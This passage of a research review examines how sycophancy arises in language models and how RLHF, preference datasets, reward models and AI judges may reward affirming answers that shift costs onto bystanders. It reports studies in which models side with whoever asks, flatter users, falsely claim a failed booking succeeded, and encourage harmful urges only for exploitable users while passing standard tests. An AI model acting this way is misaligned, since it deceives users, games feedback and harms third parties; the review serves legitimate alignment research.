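Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) later addressed the objection more directly by using live human advisers in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 and others with another participant. GPT-5.5 explicitly or implicitly affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. These human advisers were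 somewhat more agreeable than the Reddit users and columnists, but the gap between them and GPT-5.5 was still 40 percentage points.

GPT-5.5 also adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues attribute the change to the model accommodating the user's perspective. If so, the model recommended giving less to charity because the people the charity helps weren't part of the conversation.

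In a later version of their benchmark, Cheng, Yu and colleagues ran another test, this time without a human baseline. They gave models the same conflict twice, told once from each side, and in 48% of cases the models sided with whichever person was asking. Some conflicts are nobody's fault, so siding with both people may be defensible in a few cases, but a neutral adviser would be unlikely to do it this often.

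The 11 models in the Science paper date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since worked to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained to reduce sycophancy, had half the rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance.

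More recent Claude models also score low on Anthropic's automated audit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports averages of 1.60 for Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Opus 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. But the audit measures unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and a polite, factual answer recommending the soap trick would contain none of these. Results may also depend on how people reach the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports different levels of sycophancy in chat apps than through the developer access that researchers normally use.

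### What affirming answers do to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law cries when she finds out. Participants read a reply saying they either were or were not in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI.

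In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and morally unacceptable.

| Affirming answer compared with disapproving answer | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
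|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling "in the right" | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answer | about +9% | about +15% | about +9% |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions, which asked participants whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The percentages compare average ratings on seven-point scales, so the 10% fall in the live chats was about half a point. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

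A warm tone did not change these effects on judgment. Participants had a higher opinion of an answer when they believed a person had written it, but affirmation swayed them just as much when they believed an AI had.

In the live chats, the affirming model mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and it raised that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. This fits the suspicion that an answer can please a rater by leaving out how it could harm someone else. However, the researchers had told the model to defend the user, and they didn't vary the omission separately from the praise, so participants may have liked the praise and not noticed the omission.

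Some participants thought the affirming model was neutral. The Science paper says that they "frequently" called it objective, fair or honest, but in the preprint only about 7% of participants' written reflections mentioned objectivity after affirming answers, and 8% after disapproving ones. These similar rates suggest that people couldn't easily tell a biased adviser from a critical one. In the second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

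For RLHF, the quality ratings are the most relevant result. In the live chats, participants rated the affirming answers 0.46 points higher than the disapproving ones, which is roughly a third of a standard deviation, calculated from the published confidence interval. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant from the affirming group would have about a 59% chance of giving a higher rating than one from the disapproving group. If raters choosing between two answers split the same way, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the affirming answer's reward about 0.36 points higher. That difference is small in any one comparison, but a reward model could learn it if it recurred across thousands.

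### Liking praise or disliking criticism?

In these experiments, every participant received either approval or blame. The higher ratings for affirming answers could therefore mean that people like being told they are right, or just that they dislike being told they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often read neutral answers as quiet approval.

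If raters dislike only criticism, they would have no reason to mark down an answer that recommends the monthly collector to the café owner, because it needn't criticise the owner. They would be more likely to mark down an answer that warns an owner against a trick the owner has already proposed.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three AIs, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming AI, compared with the third expected by chance, so people evidently enjoy affirmation for its own sake.

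But they mostly said they chose it because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A rating form that asks which answer has the better advice might therefore produce less favouritism than one that asks which answer people prefer.

The comparison with a neutral AI also weakens the case that affirmation turns users against other people. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming AI didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI did. Much of the effect in the Science paper may have come from the disapproving model making people more self-critical. The two teams asked different questions, though, and the neutral AI may have seemed approving too. But in the researchers' three-week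 study, the affirming AI's advice itself was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than advice from the neutral or challenging AI.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found more evidence that people dislike disagreement. About 400 people used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They found the version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they rated the ordinary version about as highly as the two told to flatter. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, a model that already agrees a lot may gain little approval by agreeing more, and may lose some if it starts objecting.

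Users also may not act on advice they rate highly. Maier and colleagues found that participants rated GPT-5.5's advice much higher than human advice (d = 0.89), perhaps partly because it wrote about eight times as many words. Yet donations hardly differed, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. By a rough calculation, the AI's advice could have reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, so it may still have cost the charity a substantial amount. Even if no one followed the advice, a reward model would still learn from the ratings.

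### Raters who benefit and raters who don't

Participants in all three experiments in the Science paper were, or imagined being, the person whose conduct was in question. The Reddit users who condemned the same kinds of conduct had nothing at stake. This suggests that users are more likely to reward solutions that push risk onto bystanders than uninvolved raters are, since uninvolved raters don't save money through the soap trick or need reassurance about it.

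The way users give feedback probably adds to the problem. A user who approves a reply has usually seen only that reply, so they can't compare it with an honest alternative. They also approve it within minutes, long before any harm to a neighbour, such as a blocked drain, would appear. Users can hardly be relied on to notice harm to their neighbours when they sometimes approve answers that are bad for themselves. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, in which users at first gave positive ratings to the rare exchanges that undermined their own decision-making.

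Unlike a paid rater, however, the café owner may know that the drain is shared, sees the neighbours every day and could face their complaints if it floods. Participants in the live chats also knew the people they had upset, and the effects there were smaller than in the imagined conflicts. Affirmation might have a stronger effect when the person harmed is a stranger, but none of these experiments tested that.

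Paid raters may be less detached than they seem. If their instructions tell them to judge an answer as the user would, they are in much the same position as the participants who imagined being at fault. Those participants had no real stake, yet they preferred the affirming answers at least as strongly as people discussing their own lives did. Taking the user's point of view may therefore be enough to create the bias.

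Having no stake doesn't prevent a halo effect either. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied outsiders who read transcripts of chats with recommendation systems and scored them on qualities such as trust and rapport. Many of the scores reflected a single overall impression. A paid rater who did the same might score the soap trick well for responsibility because it seemed clever.

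No known study has asked users and uninvolved raters to judge the same answers when those answers leave a third party worse off. All the participants in the Science paper lived in the United States, and the market experiments suggest people elsewhere might respond differently. The researchers didn't vary how clever the answers were, so their results can't show whether cleverness adds to the appeal of being affirmed.

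Researchers could test this directly by showing the monthly collector and the soap trick to four groups: café owners, paid raters with no assigned viewpoint, paid raters told to think like the owner, and people who share a drain with a café. If the raters told to think like the owner chose the trick as often as the owners did, hiring uninvolved people would do little to protect the neighbours unless the instructions also changed.

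## What existing preference data and reward models favour

Some preference datasets are public, so researchers can check whether raters favoured answers that push risk onto bystanders. Three audits published between 2024 and 2026 examined such datasets, but none reports how raters judged answers of this kind. The evidence therefore has to come from related features, such as refusing a request or raising ethical concerns.

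### What counted as harmless

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The dataset dates from 2022 and had helped train more than 200 models by the time of the audit.

Anthropic collected HH in two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and picked the more helpful of two answers, considering quality, completeness and accuracy. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers, then marked which of two answers was more harmful and ignored everything else. Anthropic didn't define harm because it hoped to get more varied data.

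The café owner is asking for ordinary advice, so the request would have gone into the helpful part, alongside questions about cooking and holidays. Raters there had no instructions to consider harm. The harmless part does include victims outside the conversation, since its main topics include theft, harmful pranks and privacy, but the crowdworker in those conversations was usually asking for something plainly wrong. A reward model trained on both parts would have to generalise from requests about theft to a polite question about fryer oil.

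Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a usable answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. The models of 2022 were much weaker than today's, so newer datasets probably contain fewer such pairs. But the café's soap trick could still enter the data as a winning answer if a rater preferred it to tipping the oil straight down the sink.

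Raters' judgments of harm are also unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so pooling everyone's ratings makes the result more permissive. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which means developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

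The scale could partly explain why careful raters appear stricter, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't guarantee attention to bystanders, since a rater who never thinks about the shared drain could call the soap trick harmless every time. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

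### Features that win

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for patterns without deciding beforehand what to look for. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data using only a few features at a time, reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset. The researchers used a language model to describe each feature in words and kept the descriptions that also fitted new examples. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

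A preference dataset can show whether raters reward or punish pushing risk onto bystanders only when one answer does it and the other doesn't. If both answers to the café owner recommend a licensed collector, we can't tell from the rater's choice what they think of the soap trick.

Movva and colleagues list 160 features across the seven datasets, and none describes moving a cost onto someone else. These are among the closest:

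| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Gives practical suggestions without turning to ethical or systemic criticism | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Explains how to commit or conceal wrongdoing | −30 |
| HH | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |

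In the first two rows, raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, strongly preferred practical advice to ethical reflection and disliked talk of sustainability. These preferences look unfavourable to bystanders, but the examples suggest that the sustainability advice lost because it was irrelevant. One person asked for help building a website and got an answer that began with the environmental impact of web hosting. General hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

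A warning about the shared drain would be relevant to the café, and raters might welcome it. But a reward model could learn that responses with environmental remarks tend to lose, and then mark down the drain warning too. Movva and colleagues warn about this kind of overgeneralisation, which would leave the neighbours worse off even if every rater cared about them.

In the last three rows, preferences varied with the setting. Raters in HH and PKU-SafeRLHF tended to reject answers that helped with obvious wrongdoing. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers to their own requests, refusals lost heavily, often to unsafe answers. This fits the suspicion that users are more permissive than uninvolved raters, although the requests also differed between datasets.

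Evidence that raters like ingenuity is mixed. In Community Alignment, recommending options off the beaten path lowered an answer's win rate by 7 points, while recommending traditional, cautious choices raised it by 17. But an unusual recommendation, such as a little-known restaurant, is not really an ingenious solution. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, uses a language model to guess the principles behind raters' choices. On LMArena, it found a preference for answers that respond "with creativity and clarity", but that wording doesn't separate the two.

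The missing feature is only weak evidence that raters are indifferent to pushing risk onto bystanders. With 32 features per dataset, the method picks up common differences, and answers like the soap trick may be rare. The features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on average, but only 30% on HH, so a reward model may have learned patterns that the features miss, some of which could favour protecting bystanders. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a feature covering privacy, respect and responsible communication that tends to be stronger in answers people prefer.

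Researchers who find an unwanted preference may be able to correct it by relabelling a small amount of data. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which an unsafe answer had beaten a refusal. Training a reward model on the corrected data raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) without harming its other abilities. A developer could do the same for answers that push risk onto bystanders, but would first have to find them.

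### How much is a feature worth?

A different method starts with a list of features and measures how much reward each one earns. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied it to the 160,800 pairs in HH. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, labelled each conversation for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted a regression to the scores from a reward model:

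reward = α + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + …

Here α is a baseline for each pair, each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each β is the number of points the feature adds. Revel and colleagues call β the feature's imprint.

In an open reward model trained without HH, harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 and eloquence 1.40. In a version trained with HH, the imprints were 2.09 and 0.81. The first version scored harmless text lower than harmful text, other things being equal. If the two effects add up, the second would score an eloquent harmful answer 1.28 points below a plain harmless one. Training on HH therefore gave the reward model a strong preference for harmlessness, at least where GPT-4 Turbo could recognise the harm.

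Tone had a smaller effect. When another model reworded some of the conversations, making a preferred answer sound less positive increased the reward model's odds of favouring the other answer by 13%. An answer that warns about a flooded basement is likely to sound less positive than one that cheerfully explains the soap trick.

The same regression could test for a taste for clever cost-shifting. Researchers would label each answer for whether it is clever and whether it shifts a cost, then add a term for answers that do both:

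reward = α + a × clever + b × shifts a cost + c × (clever and shifts a cost)

If b is negative, the reward model penalises cost-shifting, and if c is positive, the penalty is smaller when the answer is clever. A halo effect would produce a positive c, but the soap trick could outscore the monthly collector without a halo effect. If cleverness adds 1 point, cost-shifting subtracts 0.6 and c is zero, the trick leads by 0.4 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. A reward model can therefore favour clever harm just because it adds more points for cleverness than it subtracts for cost-shifting.

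### Creativity as the only criterion

*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) introduced MuCE, a dataset of more than 200,000 responses that people wrote in creativity tests. At least two raters scored each response for creativity and nothing else. The researchers paired responses to the same prompt, treated the one rated more creative as the preferred answer, and trained two small language models on 42,058 of these pairs.

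They used direct preference optimization, but gave some pairs more influence than others. Each pair's weight depended on up to four qualities of the preferred response:

weight = λ_n × novelty + λ_d × diversity + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

Novelty is how much a response's words differ from each other in meaning, relative to what is usual for that prompt. Diversity is how much the response differs from other preferred responses to the prompt, and surprise is how improbable the response is according to another language model. Quality is a score from an existing reward model. The λ values set how much each measure counts.

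None of the four signals directly measures harm to others. The quality score could penalise harm if the reward model behind it had learned to, but most versions of the training left that score out or combined it with signals that reward originality. The 15 people who later compared the finished models' responses were told to judge "only on the creativity of the ideas".

MuCE includes 16,536 ideas for revenge or sabotage. In one prompt, a student plans to win an award by copying ideas from a classmate's forgotten notebook, and needs to stop the classmate from submitting them too. One highly rated response was to drop water on the notebook at the last moment to make it unreadable. A refusal, "I will not do the above", got a low rating.

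Those ratings make sense as judgments of creativity, since a flat refusal isn't creative. But training on them rewards a model for producing more ideas like the ones raters admired.

A preference for creativity doesn't always favour responses that harm other people. Another MuCE prompt describes Becky, whose roommate steals pizzas from the restaurant where they both work. A highly rated response suggests that the roommate pay for them or confess, and perhaps work off the cost by cleaning, so that he bears the loss he caused. The sabotage tests supplied only 424 of the training pairs, about 1%, while everyday problems like Becky's supplied 5,601.

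Even so, Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their creativity-trained models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic responses, including to prompts that hadn't asked for them. They don't report how often this happened, and the cause is unclear. The models may have learned from the sabotage examples, or the reward for originality may have pushed them towards shocking ideas. The creativity training may also have weakened the models' earlier safety training. Repeating the experiment without the 424 sabotage pairs would help separate these explanations.

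### Picking the best of N answers

A best-of-N test is a more direct way to find out what a reward model favours, and it doesn't require training a new model. A language model writes N answers to the same request, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If a trait becomes more common among the winners as N grows, the reward model favours that trait or something that tends to accompany it.

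Suppose each answer to the café owner has a 20% chance of shifting a cost. The share of winners that do so would then depend on the reward model as follows:

| What the reward model does | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a cost-shifting answer whenever there is one | 20% | 36% | 83% | over 99% |
| Ignores cost-shifting | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Avoids cost-shifting whenever it can | 20% | 4% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

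For a trait with probability p, the first row is 1 − (1 − p)^N and the last is p^N. A real reward model would usually fall between them. If it preferred an answer that pushes risk onto bystanders to an honest one 60% of the time, the share of risk-pushing answers at N = 2 would be about 23%.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran this test for disempowerment, which they define as leaving users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. They selected the 360 conversations most likely to produce disempowering answers from 3,600 invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled them. The researchers then compared a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, with two artificial models, one that always chose disempowering answers and one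 that always avoided them.

With the standard preference model, the share of disempowering answers changed little as N grew. The two artificial models show how far the share could have moved, so the result isn't flat merely because the answers were all alike. But the labels were noisy, which could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

Users' thumbs-up ratings had favoured such conversations, but the preference model didn't clearly favour them. This suggests that a bias in user feedback doesn't necessarily carry over fully to the model that guides training. However, the model didn't reliably discourage disempowering answers either.

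Users rated conversations well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, and they often said they regretted doing so. Users can therefore withdraw some of their approval once they see the consequences, but a neighbour's basement may flood only after they have given their rating.

To test for burden-shifting, researchers would need requests, such as how to dispose of fryer oil or where to park a delivery van, that can be solved either honestly or by shifting a burden onto a third party. A model would write 32 answers to each request. If it rarely shifted burdens, the researchers could prompt it to do so more often. People who knew the practical facts would label whether each answer shifted a burden and, separately, how ingenious it was. The researchers would then use the reward model to pick the best answer from sets of 1, 2, 4 and more,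 and track the share of winners that shifted a burden.

A rising share wouldn't be enough to show that the reward model favours harm, because the soap trick might win for being cheap. The researchers could give the reward model the same answers with three versions of the request. The first wouldn't mention the drain, the second would state that neighbours share it and that fat will set there, and the third would state that a trap catches the fat first. If the trick did equally well with the second and third versions, the harm would not be affecting the reward model's scores. If it did much worse with the second version than with the first, the reward model would be penalising the harm only when the request described it.

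Researchers could also compare clever answers with dull ones that push the same risk onto bystanders. If only the clever ones became more common as N grew, cleverness would be the likely reason.

### When an AI does the judging

AI judges can label preferences or supply training rewards directly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided one training reward for following a written constitution and another for helpfulness. No known study has tested whether AI judges are more lenient towards harmful solutions when they are clever, but some evidence shows how they handle harm in general.

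AI judges often agree well with each other. When a DeepSeek model re-judged the harmfulness of 300 answers in that study, its agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This makes careless errors less of a worry, but both judges could still be lenient in the same way.

Borderline harm is harder to judge. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested AI agents in situations involving several parties with different interests. Two AI judges agreed perfectly on clear cases, but their agreement on one small model's borderline behaviour was barely above chance (kappa 0.08), with the second judge consistently more lenient. Training significantly reduced harm according to the first judge's labels (from 47.8 to 39.2), but barely changed it according to the second's (from 42.6 to 41.4). The soap trick is probably a borderline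 case too, so whether a model learns to recommend it could depend on which judge the developer uses.

Instructions to AI judges don't always mention bystanders. The harm instructions in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) list harms such as discrimination, violence, illegal activity and irresponsible advice, but not costs to uninvolved people. A judge could still count the soap trick as irresponsible advice, but only if it worked out what happens in the drain. A judge applying Claude's constitution would have a clearer rule, since the passage quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) addresses conflicts between users' wishes and third parties' wellbeing.

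AI judges can also respond to wording that doesn't change the substance of an answer. Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". A judge with the same weakness might consider the soap trick ethical if the answer also urged consideration for the neighbours.

AI judges may not provide an independent check on a reward model. In the HH data, the reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored the answer people had rejected above the one they had preferred in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward model on these pairs. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from people's. The models may have been right in some cases, since many of the human labels were noisy.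 But if both gave too little weight to harm to bystanders, their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

An AI judge could catch harms that a hurried human rater misses, because it may draw on more knowledge of fat and drains. Researchers could give AI judges the same test as human raters, comparing the soap trick with tipping the oil down the sink, to see whether they penalise harm from a clever solution as heavily as harm from an ordinary one.

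## What training on approval does to a model

A reward model may score the soap trick only slightly higher than the monthly collector. The last step of RLHF can still make the language model suggest the trick regularly, because training keeps pushing it towards whatever scores higher. If the collector scores slightly higher instead, the same step can make the trick almost disappear.

### From a slight lean to a habit

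The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose raters who don't think of the shared drain pick the soap trick over the collector 70% of the time, because it is cheap and clever. Raters who do think of the drain pick the trick only 20% of the time. If 30% of raters think of the drain, the trick's share of wins is:

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices gives the trick a reward about 0.20 points higher.

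To limit how far training moves the model from its starting point, engineers usually measure the drift by the KL divergence, multiply it by a coefficient, β, and subtract the result from the reward. The KL divergence is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. A small β reduces the penalty for drift, so the reward has more influence. (This β is unrelated to the feature weights in the SEAL regression.)

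If training continued until no further improvement was possible, it would multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescale the results to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers:

odds of the trick after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose the model recommended the trick in 10% of its answers before training and the collector in the rest, so the odds of the trick were 1 to 9. With β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, which raises the trick's share to 45%. With β at 0.05, the share rises to 86%.

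| Raters who think of the drain | Comparisons the trick wins | Trick's share after training (β = 0.1) | Trick's share after training (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30% | 55% | 45% | 86% |
| 35% | 52.5% | 23% | 45% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Training makes the trick more common if fewer than 40% of raters think of the drain, and rarer if more do. From the 30% row to the 50% row, another fifth of the raters think of it, and at a β of 0.1 the trick's share after training falls from 45% to 1.5%, even though no rater's attitude to the neighbours has changed.

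Stronger disapproval from the raters who notice would help less. If 30% of raters noticed the trick and always rejected it, it would still win 49% of comparisons. The model learns from how often raters choose an answer, so a rater appalled by the flood counts no more than one who mildly prefers the collector.

A small liking for ingenuity could also decide the outcome. If the raters who missed the drain picked the trick 60% of the time instead of 70%, it would win only 48% of all comparisons, and its share would fall to about 5% at a β of 0.1. The modest leniency towards clever wrongdoing that psychologists have measured could therefore have a large effect if raters were otherwise almost evenly split.

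The formula describes an ideal case with two kinds of answer, a reward model that has learned the raters' choices perfectly, and training that runs to its end, though real training usually stops well before that. The percentages are best read as showing which way the trick's share moves and how sharply it can change near the break-even point.

### When the average is misleading

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the general conditions for this kind of amplification in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They compare answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. Under weak training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if their average reward is lower. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

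They also trace the reward gap back to the raters, using the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all pairings of such answers. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

The effect of strong training depends less on the average answer and more on the highest-scoring ones. In the café example, again with invented numbers, suppose nine in ten cost-shifting answers are as subtle as the soap trick and win 55% of comparisons with honest answers, while the rest are so blatant that they lose 98%. The average log-odds are then about −0.21, so weak training would make cost-shifting slightly rarer. Strong training, at a β of 0.1, would eliminate the blatant answers but make the subtle ones more common, raising the share of cost-shifting answers from 10% to about 43%. A developer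 who saw the blatant answers disappear might well conclude that training had solved the problem.

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

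They then used a best-of-N test to check whether these gaps predicted behaviour. Picking the best of more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward model favoured it, and rarer on the others. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after full reinforcement learning than before it.

The reward models scored correction higher on most of the questions, so optimising for their scores made many answers more truthful. Training on approval could have similarly mixed effects on bystanders. A reward model might give a low score to pouring fryer oil down a shared drain but a high score to leaving a delivery van across the pavement, and an overall average would hide the second result.

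The researchers also suspect, but didn't test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because people favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. For example, a café owner who thinks soap dissolves fat permanently might favour an answer that assumes it does.

### Training on what users like

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model.

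In one of their four settings, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Similarly, the café's rater can't see the pipe where the fat sets.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges and approved when it encouraged those urges. The model soon learned to encourage them, including urges to steal or be violent, which would hurt people outside the conversation. When the researchers made only 2% of users respond this way, the model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of their character and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

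As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets that include judgments of harm. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the error and started talking users out of their trips instead. In the therapist setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour from borderline ones that got through. A filter that removed advice to tip oil straight down the sink could likewise leave the soap trick in the data.

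The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, so the study doesn't measure how often real people reward it. They argue that a small minority of such people would be enough. Paid raters are also harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer. It can succeed only by exploiting weaknesses that many raters share, though many probably don't know where a drain leads.

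### Lowering the bar for everyone

The chatbot therapist could use users' descriptions to identify those who wanted encouragement. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported what happens when a model can't easily infer what its users want.

The researchers used RLVER, a published method that trains a model to be empathetic. A simulated user talks with the model, and the user's emotional state at the end is the reward. In 24.6% of the 500 standard user profiles, the user secretly wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with the share of these users set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%.

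They then gave each copy 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. They counted how often each copy said the poster was not in the wrong without mentioning anything the poster had done badly. Two AI judges labelled the replies and agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 150.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After empathy training with no validation-seekers among the users who supplied the reward, it endorsed 34–36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised endorsement by about 3 to 4 points. For this model, the increase therefore came from the mix of users, not from empathy training by itself.

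Training with validation-seekers also affected people who wanted honesty. Some versions of the posts ended with a request to be told directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across six training runs, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty and by 13 points when they made no particular request.

The model also endorsed more of the posters who had done nothing wrong, from 61% before training to between 67% and 78% after training with RLVER's standard mix. Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure separately how well the model could tell who was at fault and how much evidence it needed before endorsing someone. After training, it needed less evidence to endorse anyone, while its ability to tell who was at fault had not clearly changed.

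If training on approval has the same effect on advice that pushes risk onto bystanders, a model might still distinguish harmful shortcuts from harmless ones as well as before, but recommend both more readily. Teaching it more about the harms, such as what fat does to drains, wouldn't fix that.

A quarter of the users may have changed the answers that everyone received partly because the reward was a score, so a minority with strong reactions could outweigh a majority with weak ones. In pairwise comparisons each rater gets one vote, and the trick in the invented café example needed more than half of the votes to spread. The model also rarely challenged anyone during training, so there were few challenges to reward, and a user's opening message gave little clue to what that user wanted.

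When the researchers told the model each user's goal during training, it behaved much more like the chatbot therapist. It endorsed at least 96% of users who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, but a smaller share of at-fault users with other goals.

Most of the effect remained when the researchers stopped rewarding emotion and instead used an overall rating of the conversation from a judge that didn't know what the user wanted. In posts that asked for honesty, the gap between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none shrank only from 17 points to 13. The training conversations were in Chinese and the Reddit posts in English, so the habit also carried over to another language and kind of conversation.

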